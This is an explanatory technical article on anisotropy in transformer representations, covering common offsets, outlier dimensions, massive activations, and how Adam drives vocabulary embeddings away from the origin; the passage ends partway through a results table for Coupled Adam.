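# Anisotropy, Outlier Dimensions and Massive Activations in Transformer Representations

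## Hidden states, cosine similarity and three kinds of distortion

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models. As they process text, they represent each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that defines an arrow from the origin. A set of these vectors is *isotropic* if it favors no direction. In trained models, the vectors tend to point in similar directions, a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, and a few tokens have values thousands of times the usual size. All three are usually called *anisotropy*, a term that covers any departure from an even spread.

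These distortions share a name but have different causes, and an operation that corrects one can make another worse. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a transformer computes and a little geometry.

### How a transformer builds its vectors

A tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model has a table with one vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the *input embedding matrix*, and starts processing by looking up each token's row. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer with vectors of 512 coordinates. Large models now use many thousands.

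The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), and each block computes an update and adds it to the vector already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the result after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

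where $h_0$ is the input embedding and the two terms in the sum are the outputs of the blocks in layer $k$. The vector $h_\ell$ is the token's *hidden state* at that layer. The running sum itself is the *residual stream*, a term that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, prefer because it stresses the adding. One consequence will matter a good deal: a large number that an early block adds to some coordinate stays there until a later block adds its negative.

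Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. An attention block contains several *heads* working in parallel, and each head computes three vectors from every token's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The score between token $i$ and token $j$ is the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. A *softmax* turns the scores $s_{ij}$ into weights,

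$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}},$$

and the head's output for token $i$ is the average of the values under those weights, which a final linear map carries back into the residual stream. The weights are all positive and must sum to one. A head therefore has no way of attending to nothing: if a token's query matches no key well, the full unit of weight still has to land somewhere. Models that predict the next token also mask out everything to the right, so the opening token can attend only to itself, and it is the only token visible from every position in the text.

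The feed-forward block works on each token separately. In the 2017 design, it maps the vector from 512 coordinates up to 2,048, sets the negative values to zero, and maps the result back down to 512. Models in the Llama family instead pass one projection of the input through a smooth nonlinearity and multiply it by a second projection. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the Llama architecture in detail.

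Before each block, most current models rescale the block's input. *LayerNorm* takes the $d$ coordinates of one vector, subtracts their average $m$ and divides by their standard deviation $s$. *RMSNorm*, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute, drops the subtraction:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i - m}{s} + b_i, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}.$$

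The gains $g_i$ and biases $b_i$ are learned numbers. LayerNorm subtracts $m$, the average over the coordinates of a single token's vector, not the average over many tokens. With gains of one and biases of zero, it turns both (11, 1, 1) and (9, −1, −1) into (1.41, −0.71, −0.71), so the two vectors still share a large first coordinate. With gains of one, RMSNorm turns both (1000, 0, 0) and (2000, 0, 0) into (1.73, 0, 0), so an extreme vector keeps its direction but comes out at ordinary length.

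The 2017 transformer normalized the residual stream after each addition. In the *pre-norm* arrangement, now standard, each block normalizes only its own copy of the input and nothing rescales the stream itself, so extreme values can persist in it across many layers.

At the top of the stack, the model normalizes the last hidden state again and multiplies it by an *output embedding matrix*, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Vaswani and colleagues used the same matrix for input and output, but other models learn separate matrices.

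### Mean, covariance and cosine

Take $n$ hidden states $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from one layer. Their mean and covariance are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} x_k, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} (x_k-\mu)(x_k-\mu)^\top .$$

The vector $\mu$ is the *common offset*, the part that all the hidden states share. The covariance $\Sigma$ is a $d \times d$ matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. For any direction $u$ of length one, the variance of the cloud along $u$ is $u^\top \Sigma u$. The direction with the largest variance is the *first principal component*, or PC1. Each later component is the direction with the largest variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. PC1's share of the total variance is often used to measure how lopsided a cloud is.

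An outlier coordinate is different from a dominant PC1, since PC1 can point along a diagonal. *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* notes that particular coordinates stand out in trained models. In theory, individual coordinates should be arbitrary and the distinction should hardly matter, because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior.

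Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(v,w) = \frac{v^\top w}{\|v\|\,\|w\|}, \qquad v^\top w = v_1 w_1 + v_2 w_2 + \dots + v_d w_d .$$

Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). The dot product in its numerator has one term for each coordinate. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) divide each term by the product of the two vectors' lengths to calculate that coordinate's contribution to the similarity.

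Most of the confusion over anisotropy arises because cosine similarity depends on where the origin is, while covariance does not. Computing the covariance involves subtracting the mean $\mu$, so adding the same vector to every hidden state leaves it unchanged. The same shift can change every cosine, because cosine measures angles from the origin.

### Three clouds from one cube

The distortions can be shown in three dimensions, starting from a cloud of eight points at the corners of a cube, (±1, ±1, ±1). Its mean is zero, its variance is 1 in every direction, and two corners drawn at random, with repeats allowed, have an average cosine of zero. (Repeats are allowed because, in a large sample, many tokens would sit near each corner.) The cloud is therefore isotropic by all three measures. Each cloud below distorts it in one way.

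**Cloud A** is the cube moved ten units along one axis, to (10±1, ±1, ±1). The covariance is unchanged, with a variance of 1 in every direction, so no direction qualifies as PC1. But the cosines are now close to 1. The average dot product of two random points is $\|\mu\|^2 = 100$ and the average squared length is 100 + 3 = 103, which suggests a typical cosine of 100/103, or 0.97. Averaging the cosines exactly gives 0.98. Even (11, 1, 1) and (9, −1, −1), which were opposite corners of the original cube with a cosine of −1, now have a cosine of 0.96.

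**Cloud B** stretches the cube tenfold along one axis, to (±10, ±1, ±1). The mean stays at zero. The variances are now 100, 1 and 1, so PC1 lies along the stretched axis and accounts for 100/102 of the total, or 98%. The average cosine is exactly zero, as it was for the cube, but the stretched coordinate almost entirely determines each individual cosine. Two points have a cosine of at least 0.96 if their signs match in that coordinate, and at most −0.96 if they differ.

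**Cloud C** keeps the cube's eight points unchanged and adds a ninth at (1000, 0, 0). The new point moves the mean to (111.1, 0, 0) and raises the variance of the first coordinate to about 98,766, compared with 0.89 for each of the others. PC1 now accounts for 99.998% of the variance. The average cosine is 1/81, or about 0.01.

| Cloud | Mean | Variance by axis | PC1's share | Average cosine | Stands for |
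|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 1 | 33% (a three-way tie) | 0.98 | Common offset |
| B | (0, 0, 0) | 100, 1, 1 | 98% | 0 | Outlier dimension |
| C | (111.1, 0, 0) | 98,766, 0.89, 0.89 | 99.998% | 0.01 | Massive activation |

The three cases also need different repairs. Subtracting the mean restores the cube in A, dividing the wide coordinate by ten restores it in B, and dropping one point restores it in C. The wrong repair can badly distort the remaining points. For example, subtracting the mean from C moves the eight ordinary points to about −111 on the first axis and raises their average cosine with one another from zero to 0.9998.

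### The same shapes in real models

Cloud A illustrates the common offset. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) measures this offset with the *offset ratio* $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ is the vector of per-coordinate standard deviations. Cloud A has a $\gamma$ of 5.8. The paper reports about 15 for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, and less than 1 for the language model GPT-2. In the layers with the largest ratios, the offset comes mostly from a few coordinates whose values are large and nearly constant across inputs.

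Cloud B is an exaggerated version of an outlier dimension, a coordinate that is far larger than the others on most or all tokens. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, after mean-centering, the coordinate with the most variance accounted for about 9% of the total on average and at most 17% in any model. That is still a large share for one coordinate among thousands. Real outlier dimensions also tend to combine the features of clouds A and B. Timkey and van Schijndel found dimensions in BERT, GPT-2 and similar models that lie far from zero and also vary widely, and named them *rogue dimensions*.

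Cloud C, by contrast, is barely exaggerated. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found values of about 2,000 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median magnitude was 0.2. These values occurred in only two coordinates, on the opening token and on the first period or line break. Such a value is a *massive activation*, and a token that has one is a *spike token*. They also tested whether the coordinates with massive activations were the same as outlier dimensions. Using an existing definition that requires large values on many tokens, they identified 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them had massive activations.

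Language models show the same effect on variance as the toy cloud. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. Leaving out the first token of each sequence, like dropping the one point from the toy cloud, cut PC1's share in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, so the first token cannot be the only cause in that model.

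### One word, opposite verdicts

Researchers call all three distortions anisotropy, but two standard definitions of the term give opposite results for each cloud. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words, with zero meaning isotropic. He found that two random words in GPT-2's last layer had an almost perfect cosine similarity and described the vectors as occupying a narrow cone. By this measure, A is severely anisotropic and B and C are isotropic. In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) define isotropy strictly as a property of the covariance matrix, which must be proportional to the identity. By this definition, A is perfectly isotropic, while B and C are about as anisotropic as a cloud can be.

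Recent work has not settled on one meaning of "anisotropy". *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) opens with the narrow cone and high cosines, then a few paragraphs later connects anisotropy with concentration along a few dominant directions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses the word when outlier dimensions with large activations concentrate variance in a few directions, and Delisle and Tan call models in which massive activations dominate PC1 "highly anisotropic". The full title of *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) also mentions turning massive activations into control knobs. A reader told only that a model is anisotropic cannot tell which cloud it resembles or which repair would help.

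### Why interpretability researchers care

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal vectors to work out what it computes, and many of their methods assume that concepts correspond to directions. Under the *linear representation hypothesis*, as Barez and colleagues describe it, the dot product of a hidden state with a concept's direction approximates how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the hidden state should push the model's behavior toward the concept. They regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. Many tools depend on it, including sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. All three distortions interfere with reading concepts from directions. If a concept lies along the diagonal (1, 1, 0)/√2, its readings on the plain cube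 are 1.4, 0 or −1.4, which separates the tokens that have it from those that do not. On cloud A the readings are 8.5, 7.1 or 5.7, so a detector with its threshold at zero finds the concept in every token. On cloud B, the wide coordinate alone determines the sign of every reading. On cloud C, PC1 reflects a single token, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the main thing the layer represents.

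## The narrow cone of embeddings

Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, described a narrow cone in *static* word embeddings two years before Ethayarajh described one in GPT-2's hidden states. Static embeddings give each word a single vector regardless of the sentence around it. A transformer's input embedding matrix is also static, but its hidden states are *contextual*, so the word "bank" has a different hidden state in every sentence. Papers on the cone often switch between the two kinds of vector, but a model can have a large common offset in one and hardly any in the other.

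### Skip-gram vectors

Skip-gram with negative sampling is an algorithm behind word2vec, a popular source of static embeddings. It learns two vectors for each word $i$, a word vector $w_i$ and a context vector $c_i$, and turns their dot products into probabilities with $\sigma_{ij} = 1/(1+e^{-w_i^\top c_j})$. Whenever word $j$ occurs near word $i$, the algorithm also draws $S$ random "negative" words and changes $w_i$ in proportion to

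$$(1-\sigma_{ij})\,c_j \;-\; \sum_{s=1}^{S}\sigma_{is}\,c_s .$$

Each update pulls $w_i$ toward the context vector of its real neighbor and pushes it away from those of $S$ random words. Early in training the dot products are near zero, so every $\sigma$ is near 0.5 and the pushes outweigh the pull by $S$ to one. The word vectors and context vectors therefore move into opposite regions. Their dot products become negative, which shrinks the $\sigma_{is}$ and weakens the pushes until they balance the pull.

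Mimno and Thompson trained 50-dimensional vectors for about 70,000 words of Wikipedia text and sampled 400 words, 100 from each of four frequency bands. All 400 had a large positive dot product with the mean vector, while the context vectors pointed the other way. Raising the number of negative samples, $S$, from 1 to 15 steadily strengthened the effect, and the number of dimensions mattered much less. Vectors from GloVe, a similar algorithm with a different objective, did not line up this way, and those for rare words pointed away from the mean. The cone therefore came from the training objective, not from English itself.

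The shared offset also did little harm to the vectors' agreement with human similarity judgments. Subtracting the mean lowered the correlation from 0.283 to 0.271 on one benchmark and raised it from 0.556 to 0.575 on another. Such offsets are common in static embeddings. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, 2025) cites Mu and Viswanath, who found a nonzero common vector in every static model they examined.

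### Random words in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2

Ethayarajh studied how much a word's vector changes with its context in ELMo, a two-layer recurrent model, and in 12-layer versions of the transformers BERT and GPT-2. Each model's input layer is counted as layer 0. The sentences came from the SemEval semantic similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, where many words recur in different sentences. Ethayarajh left out words that appeared in fewer than five distinct contexts.

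The main measurement was *self-similarity*, the average cosine between the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that a layer gives one word in $n$ contexts:

$$\text{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos(x_j, x_k).$$

A layer that ignored context would have a self-similarity of 1. The meaning of a lower score, such as 0.95, depends on how similar unrelated words are. If two unrelated words typically had a cosine of 0.99, a word with that score would resemble itself less than it resembled a random other word. Ethayarajh therefore estimated the average cosine between 1,000 randomly sampled word occurrences in each layer and subtracted this baseline from the self-similarity.

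Later work on anisotropy focused on the baseline. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 through 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo also tended to have higher baselines in their upper layers, though BERT's penultimate layer was well above its last. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds vectors from characters without using context, had a baseline of about zero. Because almost every contextual layer had a higher baseline than its model's input layer, Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy is inherent to contextualization, or at least a by-product of it.

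Adjusted self-similarity fell with depth in all three models. It was lowest in GPT-2, whose last layer Ethayarajh judged almost maximally context-specific. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest scores, although they are not ambiguous. The variety of a word's contexts therefore seems to matter more than its number of meanings. Words from the same sentence were more alike than random words at every layer of BERT, but not in most layers of GPT-2.

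### What a high average cosine implies

An average cosine of 0.6 or 0.99 sounds like evidence that the vectors have little room to differ. A short calculation shows why it need not be. Write each vector as the common offset plus its own deviation, $x_i = \mu + \delta_i$. Assume that the deviations are at right angles to $\mu$ and to one another, and that they all have the same length, which must then be $\|\sigma\|$, the denominator of the offset ratio $\gamma$. For two different vectors,

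$$x_i^\top x_j = \|\mu\|^2, \qquad \|x_i\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \|\sigma\|^2,$$

and so

$$\cos(x_i,x_j) = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+\|\sigma\|^2} = \frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

An offset as long as the typical deviation ($\gamma = 1$) gives a cosine of 0.5. The cosine rises to 0.9 at $\gamma = 3$ and 0.99 at $\gamma = 10$. The derivation does not limit how many directions the deviations can use, so they can fill the whole space around $\mu$ evenly, as the cube did in cloud A.

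The assumption about angles roughly holds when the variance is spread over many dimensions, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. It fails when an outlier dimension holds much of the variance. The dot products between deviations matter less for the average cosine, because deviations from a mean cancel when averaged over all pairs. Equal length is the weakest assumption. In cloud C, where one point is hundreds of times longer than the rest, the formula gives 0.11 and the true average is 0.01. In GPT-2, a cosine of 0.6 would require $\gamma \approx 1.2$, but Simon and colleagues measured a ratio below 1. Either the two studies sampled different layers and texts, or the formula does not fit that model well.

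The formula also exposes a problem with subtracting the baseline. Suppose that the deviations of one word in two contexts have a cosine of $\rho$. The cosine of the full vectors is then $(\gamma^2+\rho)/(1+\gamma^2)$, and subtracting the baseline leaves

$$\frac{\rho}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

Subtracting the baseline corrects the zero point but not the scale. With a baseline of 0.99, adjusted self-similarity cannot exceed 0.01, even for a word whose vector never changes. The low score in GPT-2's last layer is therefore not enough to show that the layer is highly context-specific. Scores in the middle layers are more informative because a baseline of 0.6 allows them to reach 0.4. Subtracting $\mu$ from the vectors before taking cosines would avoid the problem and, under the same assumptions, give $\rho$ directly.

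### A cone or a shifted ball

Seen from the origin, a distant ball and a real cone look the same. To build a cone, take an axis $a$ of length 1 and vectors of the form $r(a+u)$, where $u$ is a random deviation of length 1/3 at right angles to $a$. Let the stretch $r$ be 1 for half of the vectors and 9 for the others. Their average cosine is 0.9, the same as for a ball with $\gamma = 3$. But when the mean is removed, the ball becomes an even cloud around the origin, while the cone still has 78% of its variance along $a$. (The cone's own $\gamma$ is only 1.1, from which the formula would predict a cosine of 0.55.)

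Average cosine cannot separate the two shapes because it ignores length. If pairs may repeat, as in the toy clouds, it equals

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(x_i,x_j) = \left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{x_i}{\|x_i\|}\right\|^2,$$

the squared length of the mean after every vector has been scaled to length 1. It measures how far the center of the rescaled cloud lies from the origin, and nothing about the cloud's spread around that center.

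In *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021) explain that the narrow cone surprised researchers because it suggested that transformers neglect most of the capacity of their high-dimensional spaces. But a shifted ball still uses every direction. The shift doesn't change the distances between its points, and a layer that computes $Wx+b$ can cancel the offset's contribution, $W\mu$, by adjusting $b$.

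Static embedding matrices are better described as a ball than as a narrow cone. According to the summary in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026), Biś and colleagues (2021) argued that much of the apparent anisotropy comes from a shift common to all the embeddings, and that subtracting the mean leaves them closer to isotropic. Biś and colleagues examined the vocabulary matrices of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, so their result does not settle the shape of the hidden states.

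Hidden states may form separate clusters rather than a single cloud. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds (curved surfaces within the larger space) in models such as BERT and ERNIE, and argued that isotropy exists within them. If hidden states are clustered this way, an average cosine over all of them mixes the positions of the clusters with the spread inside each one. Ding and colleagues took Cai and colleagues' result to suggest that transformers already use the capacity of their spaces.

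Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy*, confirmed only part of this. They grouped hidden states with k-means clustering, subtracted each cluster's mean, and measured isotropy again. BERT and RoBERTa became almost isotropic, but GPT-2 remained far from it, contrary to the findings of Cai and colleagues. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that the earlier work's use of cosine similarity may explain the difference. The identity above supports this explanation, because when the vectors in a centered cluster have similar lengths, their average cosine must be near zero, even if they all lie along one line. Local isotropy therefore needs a test based on variance.

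### Hidden states in current models

Models newer than those of 2019 also have high average cosines. Holmström and colleagues compared 21 models from five families by averaging the cosine over 5,000 random pairs of hidden states. They also counted the principal components needed to explain 98% of the variance at the layer where languages appeared to share the most structure.

| Model | Average cosine | Components for 98% of variance |
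|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine, but OPT's variance is spread over thousands of directions, so it resembles the shifted ball, while Qwen3's lies almost entirely in two. Qwen3 has a second distortion that does not show up in the average cosine. Massive activations are an obvious candidate for the cause, because they can put nearly all of a layer's variance into PC1.

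Ethayarajh's conclusion that upper layers are more anisotropic has held up less well. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) found that the average cosine fell in the final layers of the Gemma 3 models they studied. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports a different profile for Llama models, with a jump in the second layer, a fall, a stable stretch in the middle layers and, in most versions, another rise near the end. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the average was roughly flat across layers, at about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model and 0.8 for Pythia.

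Some of this disagreement comes from sampling. The 2026 figures of 0.2 and 0.8 come from comparing only the final tokens of different prompts. The same paper cites a study that found rising cosines in Llama, and attributes the difference to that study's use of tokens from a single prompt, which influence one another as they pass through the layers.

Average cosine also varies with the language of the text. Meyer and Buys sampled 1,000 token pairs per layer in each of 30 languages, using nine Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. Languages with less text on the web generally had higher average cosines. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between the amount of text and the cosine was −0.95 in the last layer and −0.93 at half depth. At half depth, however, the correlation between the amount of text and IsoScore, the covariance-based measure, was only 0.06. Languages with less text had a larger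 common offset at that depth, but their variance was not consistently more or less evenly spread. A measurement of anisotropy thus depends on the layer, the tokens and the language as well as on the model.

### Six input embedding matrices

Static embedding matrices in recent models look quite different from hidden states. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) measured the input embedding matrices of six models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters. The first two columns of numbers below are from that paper, and the last gives the offset ratio the cosine would imply if all the vectors had similar lengths.

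| Model | Length of mean vector | Average cosine | Implied $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Shravan concluded that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model, excluding SmolLM2. That ranking uses the length of the mean vector, which depends on the scale of the embedding matrix. Multiplying every embedding by 100 would make the mean 100 times longer without changing any angles. Given the length of its mean and an average cosine of only 0.05, GPT-OSS-120B's vectors must be roughly 100 units long, compared with about 1 to 3 for the other models. Its mean is long mainly because all its vectors are long. SmolLM2-135M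 has by far the longest mean relative to the spread of its vectors. Shravan attributes its high cosine to the model's small size and limited training.

The embedding matrices also show that a large offset in the hidden states need not come from the input. Random pairs of rows in Qwen3-32B's matrix are almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.02, while pairs of hidden states in the smaller Qwen3-8B have an average cosine of 0.99. Unless the two models' input embeddings differ greatly, the layers of Qwen3 must create nearly all of that alignment.

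## Why vocabulary vectors drift away from the origin

The output embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a language model scores a token by taking the dot product of its vector with the last hidden state. During training, these vocabulary vectors tend to move away from the origin together, which gives the matrix a common offset like cloud A's. The drift comes from how the softmax and the optimizer (the algorithm that uses gradients to update the weights) handle frequent and rare tokens.

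### Representation degeneration

In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) trained the standard 2017 transformer to translate English into German and plotted its vocabulary vectors in two dimensions. The vectors lay in a narrow cone, and almost every pair had a positive cosine. Gao and colleagues called this *representation degeneration* and argued that it limits what a model can express. In a similar plot, word2vec vectors were spread around the origin, although Mimno and Thompson had measured a clear offset from the origin in skip-gram vectors.

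At each position in the text, the training objective pulls the vector of the actual next token toward the hidden state and pushes every other token's vector away from it. For nearly every token, far more steps push its vector away than pull it closer, since even a common word like "is" accounts for only about 1% of the words in the translation data.

Gao and colleagues analyzed the limiting case of a token that never appears, so training only pushes its vector away from the hidden states. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, moving the token's vector along that direction always lowers the loss, so the best vector is infinitely long. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states (the smallest convex region containing them all) excludes the origin.

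LayerNorm makes this almost certain. Before LayerNorm applies its gains $g_i$ and biases $b_i$, it produces coordinates $z_i$ that sum to zero. The vector with coordinates $1/g_i$ therefore has the dot product

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{g_i}\,(g_i z_i + b_i) = \sum_i \frac{b_i}{g_i}$$

with the normalized hidden state, and this is the same number for every token in every text. Unless it happens to be exactly zero, either this vector or its negative points away from all the hidden states at once. RMSNorm has neither the subtraction nor the biases, so the guarantee does not extend to models that use it.

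Tokens that are merely rare should behave similarly. Two rare tokens are both absent from almost every sentence, so their vectors minimize nearly the same loss and should end up close together. However, the proofs fix all other parameters at well-trained values, while in real training the hidden states change along with the vocabulary vectors.

To counter this drift, Gao and colleagues added the average cosine between vocabulary vectors to the loss, which penalizes a shared offset. This raised the BLEU translation score (higher is better) from 27.3 to 28.4 for English to German and from 31.0 to 31.9 for German to English. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that degeneration is still likely under certain conditions, even with this penalty.

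### The gradient on each vocabulary vector

The pushes and pulls have exact sizes. Let $e_i$ be the vector of token $i$, $h$ the last hidden state after normalization, and $l_i = e_i \cdot h$ the token's score, or *logit*. If $t$ is the token that actually came next, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_t = -\,l_t + \log \sum_j \exp(l_j).$$

Differentiating with respect to $l_i$ gives $p_i - \delta_{it}$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of token $i$, and $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Since the derivative of $l_i$ with respect to $e_i$ is $h$, the gradient is

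$$g_i = -(\delta_{it} - p_i)\,h.$$

Each step of gradient descent moves the correct token's vector by an amount proportional to $(1-p_t)h$ and each other token's vector by an amount proportional to $-p_i h$. Every vector except the correct one therefore moves in the same direction, away from the hidden state $h$. Biś and colleagues called this the *common enemy effect* and considered it the cause of the shared offset.

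Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, object that this account ignores the sizes of the pushes. The probabilities sum to one, so over the whole vocabulary

$$\sum_i g_i = -\Big(1 - \sum_i p_i\Big)h = 0.$$

The pull on the correct token exactly balances all the pushes combined, so the gradients sum to zero. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so the changes sum to zero too and the mean vocabulary vector $\mu$ never moves. The same holds if the gradients are averaged over a batch or over past steps. Skip-gram training lacks this balance because its pushes outweigh its pulls early on.

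Under SGD, the mean of the vocabulary vectors stays fixed, so the vocabulary as a whole cannot shift. Rare tokens' vectors can still cluster on one side of the origin if the frequent tokens' vectors move far enough the other way.

### How Adam moves the mean

Most language models train with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for every weight. It keeps a running average of each gradient, $\hat m_i$, and a running average of its square, $\hat v_i$, called the *second moment*. The change to a vocabulary vector is

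$$\Delta e_i = -\,\eta\,\frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the division is done coordinate by coordinate. The averages $\hat m_i$ still sum to zero over the vocabulary. But once Adam has divided each of them by a different number, the results generally do not.

The divisor depends on how common the token is. A token gets large gradients when it is the correct answer, which happens at a rate equal to its frequency. At other times it gets small gradients, and Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the average square of these small gradients is also proportional to frequency. They then measured the second moment directly in models of three sizes, and a line proportional to frequency fitted well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.85. A token that is 100 times rarer has a second moment about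 100 times smaller, so it takes a step about ten times larger for the same gradient.

To see the effect with three tokens, suppose that A makes up 90% of a text, B 9% and C 1%. The hidden state is always the same vector $h$ of length 1, and the untrained model gives each token a probability of 1/3. Each step pulls the correct token's vector along $h$ with strength 2/3 and pushes the other two in the opposite direction with strength 1/3 each. The table gives the average for each token over the text, where positive numbers mean a pull along $h$.

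| Token | Average pull or push | Average squared gradient | Its square root | Adam's step, in learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (90%) | +0.567 | 0.411 | 0.641 | +0.88 |
| B (9%) | −0.243 | 0.141 | 0.376 | −0.65 |
| C (1%) | −0.323 | 0.114 | 0.338 | −0.96 |
| Sum | 0 | | | −0.72 |

SGD would use the numbers in the first column, which cancel. Adam divides the pull on A by 0.641 and the push on C by only 0.338, so the pushes add up to more than the pull. The mean of the three vectors moves directly away from the hidden state by 0.24 times the learning rate per step.

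In this example, the drift would stop once the predictions matched the frequencies, because every average gradient would then be zero. Real vocabulary vectors keep drifting. In 125-million-parameter models trained by Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, the mean vector had a length of 1.10 after 5 billion training tokens, 1.58 after 10 billion and 2.14 after 20 billion.

Adam's short memory may be part of the reason. With the settings in those runs, a gradient's contribution to the second moment halves about every 14 steps. If a token is missing from a thousand consecutive batches, its second moment shrinks until it matches the weak pushes on the token's vector, and Adam then enlarges those pushes to nearly full-sized steps (one learning rate per coordinate). When the token appears, its large gradient also inflates the second moment, which limits the total pull to about six full-sized steps, too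 few to cancel the thousand pushes. Under SGD, one strong pull can cancel them.

### Coupled Adam

If unequal second moments cause the drift, making them equal should stop it. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk replaced each token's second moment with the average over the vocabulary,

$$\hat\nu = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\hat v_i,$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens. Every vocabulary vector then has the same effective learning rate, so the changes again sum to zero. This method, *Coupled Adam*, applies only to the embeddings, and ordinary Adam trains the rest of the network.

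The tests of Coupled Adam used GPT-2-style models with 125, 355 and 760 million parameters, trained on 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens with three random seeds for each combination. They also included models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens with one run per setting. The isotropy score below runs from 0 to 1 and is sensitive to a shared offset. Word similarity is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the vectors' cosine similarities and human judgments on four benchmarks. Each cell gives the result for standard Adam, then for Coupled Adam.

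| Parameters, training tokens | Isotropy | Word similarity | Test loss | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 5B | 0.31 → 0.94 | 15 → 55 | 3.14 → 3.12 | 0.340 → 0.339 |
| 125M, 20B | 0.10 → 0.83 | 5 → 57 | 3.03 → 2.97 | 0.346 → 0.350 |
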